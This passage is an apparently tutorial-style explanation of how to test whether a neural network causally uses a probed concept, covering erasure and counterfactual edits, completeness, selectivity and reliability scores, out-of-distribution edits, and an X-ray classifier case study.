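To test for causal use, the builder changes the concept in the activation and reruns the original head. One way is to erase the concept, by giving every input the same value along the probe's direction. If $\hat w$ is this direction, scaled to length 1, and $\mu$ is the average activation, the edited activation is

$$z' = z - \big((z - \mu)\cdot \hat w\big)\,\hat w.$$

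Another test is to set the concept to its opposite, for example by moving the activation across the probe's boundary to the same distance on the other side. Researchers call this a counterfactual edit. In the bear network, the boundary for "muscular body" is at $z_1 = 1.5$. If 1.5 is also the average of $z_1$, the two tests give the following probabilities of grizzly.

| Edit | Activation | Original head | Replacement head |
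|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Erase "muscular body" | (1.5, 2) | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Set it to its opposite | (2, 2) | 0.82 | 0.38 |

Almost any large enough edit will change some answers, so the builder should repeat the test with random directions of equal length. For a linear head and an activation of 512 numbers, a random step typically has about one twenty-third of the largest effect possible for a step of that length. Editing a concept that matters to the head should have a clearly larger effect than a random step.

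Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, applied this kind of test to an image classifier. They erased concepts they had found in its activations and measured how much the difference between two classes' logits changed, using pairs such as beagle and English foxhound. Measuring a single logit could be misleading, because erasing a general "hound" pattern may lower both logits without favouring either breed. Across 202 pairs of classes, erasing the two concepts their method ranked highest shifted the difference more, on average, than erasing two at random.

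Erasing a concept to test whether a network uses it goes back to amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), they found a property's direction with a linear probe, removed that direction, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

However, removing a single direction often fails to erase the concept. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why with an activation that stores a yes-or-no concept $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$. If the probe reads the first copy, removing its direction leaves $(0, y)$, which still contains the concept. A head that reads the first copy now fails, while a head that reads the second works as before.

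Jiang checked for this by training a new probe on the edited activations. The experiments used small sequence models that track a running state, such as the number of open brackets. In a transformer trained on the bracket task, removing the first probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy by close to a third, yet a new probe was 100% accurate. New probes recovered the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked.

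Jiang concludes that neither a large drop nor a drop near zero shows whether the model needed the concept. For a fixed head, a large drop does show that the head responds to that direction, but a drop near zero is harder to interpret because the head may be using another copy of the concept.

The remedy is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, removes its direction, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. In two pretrained models, removing all these directions reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. A concept stored in a nonlinear form could still remain.

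Random directions are a fair control for erasure only if the activations vary along them about as much as along the probe's direction, since otherwise there is little to remove. The activations can also vary little along the probe's direction. In a pretrained Mamba model, they varied no more along it than along a random direction, and removing it reduced accuracy by only 0.02%. Removing the full set of directions eliminated almost all of the accuracy. Someone who had removed only the probe's direction would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't use the concept.

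### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

A test of whether the network uses a concept depends on how well the edit works. Canby and colleagues score edits with validation probes, which they train separately from the probe that guides the edit, because an edit may change the guiding probe's output without changing much else. The concepts also have to be independent of each other in the data for the validation probes, so that a probe for one concept can't rely on another.

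For a yes-or-no concept, let $p'$ be the validation probe's score after the edit and $t$ the wanted value, 0 or 1. For another concept that should stay the same, let $r$ and $r'$ be the scores before and after. Then

$$\text{completeness } C = 1 - |p' - t|, \qquad \text{selectivity } S = 1 - \frac{|r' - r|}{\max(r,\, 1 - r)}.$$

If the aim is to erase the concept, the target is a score of 0.5, and completeness is $1 - 2|p' - 0.5|$. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and the final figures are averages over many inputs. Reliability is their harmonic mean,

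$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S},$$

which is low if either one is low. Without this penalty, an edit that did nothing would look respectable, because it is perfectly selective.

Suppose the validation probes in the bear example match the original ones. The edit to $(3, 2)$ raises "muscular body" to 0.82 and lowers "water" from 0.73 to 0.45, which gives a completeness of 0.82, a selectivity of 0.62 and a reliability of 0.70. The edit to $(3, 3.5)$ does not change "water", so its selectivity is 1 and its reliability is 0.90. Yet this edit misled us about the replacement head. A high reliability score rules out side effects only on the measured concepts.

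Canby and colleagues compared six methods on BERT. Each was meant to change the grammatical number of a verb's subject (singular or plural) without changing that of another noun, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". INLP and RLACE erase the subject's number. AlterRep uses the same probe directions as INLP but moves the activation to the opposite side of each boundary. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack change the activation to push a nonlinear probe's output towards the opposite value, with a limit on how much each entry can change. The table shows each method's most reliable setting at the last layer.

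| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Opposite, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Opposite, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Opposite, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Opposite, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erase | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erase | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The more reliable edits also tended to change BERT's choice of verb more. AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero at most settings, as we would expect if BERT uses the subject's number to choose the verb and the edit reverses that number.

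The low scores for erasure don't necessarily conflict with Jiang's results, because the two papers measure different things. Jiang trains a new probe after the edit, which shows whether the information is still there. Canby and colleagues keep the validation probe fixed, and it was not trained on activations without the concept. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the probe's output for an activation with number erased may mean little. They suspect this is why erasure scores badly. The original head is also fixed and was not trained on such activations, so its response may be equally hard to interpret. Setting a concept to its opposite avoids this problem, because both values occur in real inputs.

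*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison on newer models with HDMI, a method that edits without a probe. HDMI moves the activation in the direction that raises the logit of one word, such as "are", and lowers that of another, such as "is". The paper compares HDMI with three of the counterfactual methods, but not with erasure. These are the results for the same kind of agreement task, again at the last layer.

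| Method | Llama-3-8B completeness | Llama-3-8B selectivity | Llama-3-8B reliability | Pythia-70M reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

(The paper's appendix gives 0.47 instead of 0.61 for PGD on Pythia.)

No method was best on every task. Khorasani and colleagues also used CausalGym, a collection of grammar tasks, and several methods scored close to 1 on some of them. On one task with Llama, FGSM had a reliability of 0.96, while HDMI had only 0.63. On another, FGSM had a completeness of 0.98 but a selectivity of 0.05, so its reliability was 0.10.

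HDMI reverses the usual test. It starts from a direction that is certain to affect the answer and checks whether the concept changes along it. In the bear example, the direction that favours grizzly is $(2, -1)$ for the original head and $(0, -1)$ for the replacement head. A step along $(2, -1)$ raises "muscular body", but a step along $(0, -1)$ doesn't, so this test also distinguishes the two heads. However, it can suggest that a head uses a concept when it doesn't. "Water" falls along both directions, and it would fall even if the head responded to something else whose direction partly overlaps with that of "water".

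### Edits outside the normal range

An edit can also change the answer by a route that the network never takes on real inputs. Suppose the bear network's head computes

$$1.5 - z_2 + 4\max(0,\; z_1 - 2.5),$$

and $z_1$ never exceeds 2.5 for any real photo. The last term is then always zero, so the head ignores $z_1$ in practice. But the edit to $(3, 2)$ makes this term 2, which raises the logit to 1.5 and the probability of grizzly to 0.82. The test would suggest that the network uses "muscular body", when it has only shown what happens to an activation that no photo produces.

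In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call this a hidden pathway. They found that three common types of edit moved activations away from their natural distribution. Such a shift can be harmless. For instance, an unusual value of $z_1$ makes no difference if the rest of the network responds only to $z_2$. In one constructed example, adding the difference between two classes' average activations changed the class in both test cases, but one of those changes depended entirely on a unit that was silent for every natural input.

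Another advantage of probing the last hidden layer is that the linear head after it contains no dormant units. The chest X-ray network of Laguna and colleagues has more layers after the edited one, and these could contain dormant pathways. On simulated data, their edits did move activations outside the usual region.

The obvious check is to measure how far an edited activation lies from its nearest real activations, and compare this with the distances between real activations. Grant and colleagues also compare whole distributions using the Earth Mover's Distance, which measures how much one set of points would have to move to match the other. They suggest projecting an edited activation back onto the range of real activations and rerunning the network. If the edit's effect disappears, it probably depended on the activation leaving that range.

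An edit's distance from real activations is, by itself, a poor guide to whether the edit worked for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which edits were misleading because they relied on those pathways. They ran 1.4 million edits that changed either a subject's number or a pronoun's gender. On the gender task, distance from real activations identified the misleading edits with an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing. The misleading edits were often closer to real activations than the genuine edits were, possibly because a hidden pathway lets a small edit change the answer.

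Liu and Chen got better results by checking later layers. They limited each unit there to its range on ordinary inputs with the same answer, then measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. This identified misleading edits with an AUROC between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed units outside their range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual, the AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

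In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied on units outside their range. This is reassuring, but the same check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination of unit values was unusual.

### Why the X-ray edits didn't help

Editing the true findings into the untuned X-ray network did not improve its predictions. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the network may not rely strongly on these findings. Instead or in addition, the probe may be too inaccurate for the edits to be informative, since its AUPR was only 0.170.

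The network probably does not already use the findings so well that correcting them adds nothing. The findings nearly determine the answer, so a network that used them that well should have an AUROC close to 1, but this one had 0.789.

The experiment also measured whether the predictions improved rather than how much they changed. If some edits to the X-rays improved predictions and others worsened them, the effects could cancel out in the average and hide a strong dependence on the findings. A test of whether the network uses the findings should therefore report the average absolute change in its logit.

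The following measurements would help distinguish the two explanations. The builder should take them for each finding, because the network may use only some findings.

| Measurement | If the network doesn't use the finding | If the probe reads it poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's accuracy on new patients | Can be high | Low |
| Validation probe's score after the edit | Can change as intended | Changes little, or other findings change too |
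| Change in the logit, compared with random edits | No larger | Often no larger |
| The same edit through a more accurate probe | Still no larger than random | Larger, if the network uses the finding |

The third row is the closest to what the original experiment measured, but it can't separate the explanations by itself. The last row is the most informative. The builder could try a nonlinear probe, more labelled patients or an earlier layer, then repeat the edits for the findings the new probe reads well. They should also move the activation the same distance in the direction that most affects the network's answer. If even this hardly changes the logit, the edits were too small to test whether the network uses the concepts.

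A more accurate probe may be hard to find. Even the bottleneck model trained on the same X-rays had an AUPR of only 0.224. The labels are another limit, because a program extracted them from the radiologists' reports. If the program often missed fractures that the reports mentioned, a good probe would look worse than it is. Doctors could label a few hundred scans by hand to check this.

### Why success after fine-tuning doesn't settle it

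Fine-tuning made the same X-ray edits effective, but it changed the head's weights, so the result applies to the tuned network rather than the original. If we tuned the replacement head, $1.5 - z_2$, on bears with corrected "muscular body" scores, it would learn to use $z_1$, and a test would then detect a dependence that the tuning had created.

Success after tuning isn't even good evidence that the probe reads the findings, because the edits write the true labels into the activation along whatever directions the probe provides. If the probe has learned nothing and its direction for "fracture" is arbitrary, the edits still push the activation one way for patients with a fracture and the other way for patients without one. A tuned head can learn to use this signal, and its predictions will then improve whenever someone supplies the true labels. The builder can measure this effect by repeating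 the tuning with a probe trained on shuffled labels.

The tuned X-ray network also made slightly better predictions without any edits. That improvement can't come from supplied labels, because nobody supplies any in that case, but it still doesn't show what the original head used.

### Are activation edits faithful to the network?

Laguna and colleagues describe their method as "faithful to the original architecture and representations". This is accurate about what the method leaves unchanged, since the network keeps its layers and even the tuned version computes the same activations for unedited inputs. But the claim is weaker than it may sound, given the three meanings of faithfulness.

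| Meaning | Edits to the original network | Edits after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic faithfulness | Depends on the probe, which is weak for the X-rays | The same, since the probe doesn't change |
| Fidelity | Exact when there are no edits | Not guaranteed, because the head has changed |
| Causal use | Not shown for the X-rays | May be a product of the tuning |

Fidelity is exact in the original network only because the original head still makes the prediction. This is an advantage over a concept head, which may give different answers. But any probe, even one with random directions, has exact fidelity as long as nobody edits the activation.

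The evidence for causal use is better for the animal photographs, where edits improved the untuned network's predictions except with the cosine-based distance. But because the attributes belong to whole species, the edits could have pushed the activation towards the right species without the network using "stripes" or "claws" separately. A better test would edit one attribute at a time and compare each edit with random edits of the same length.
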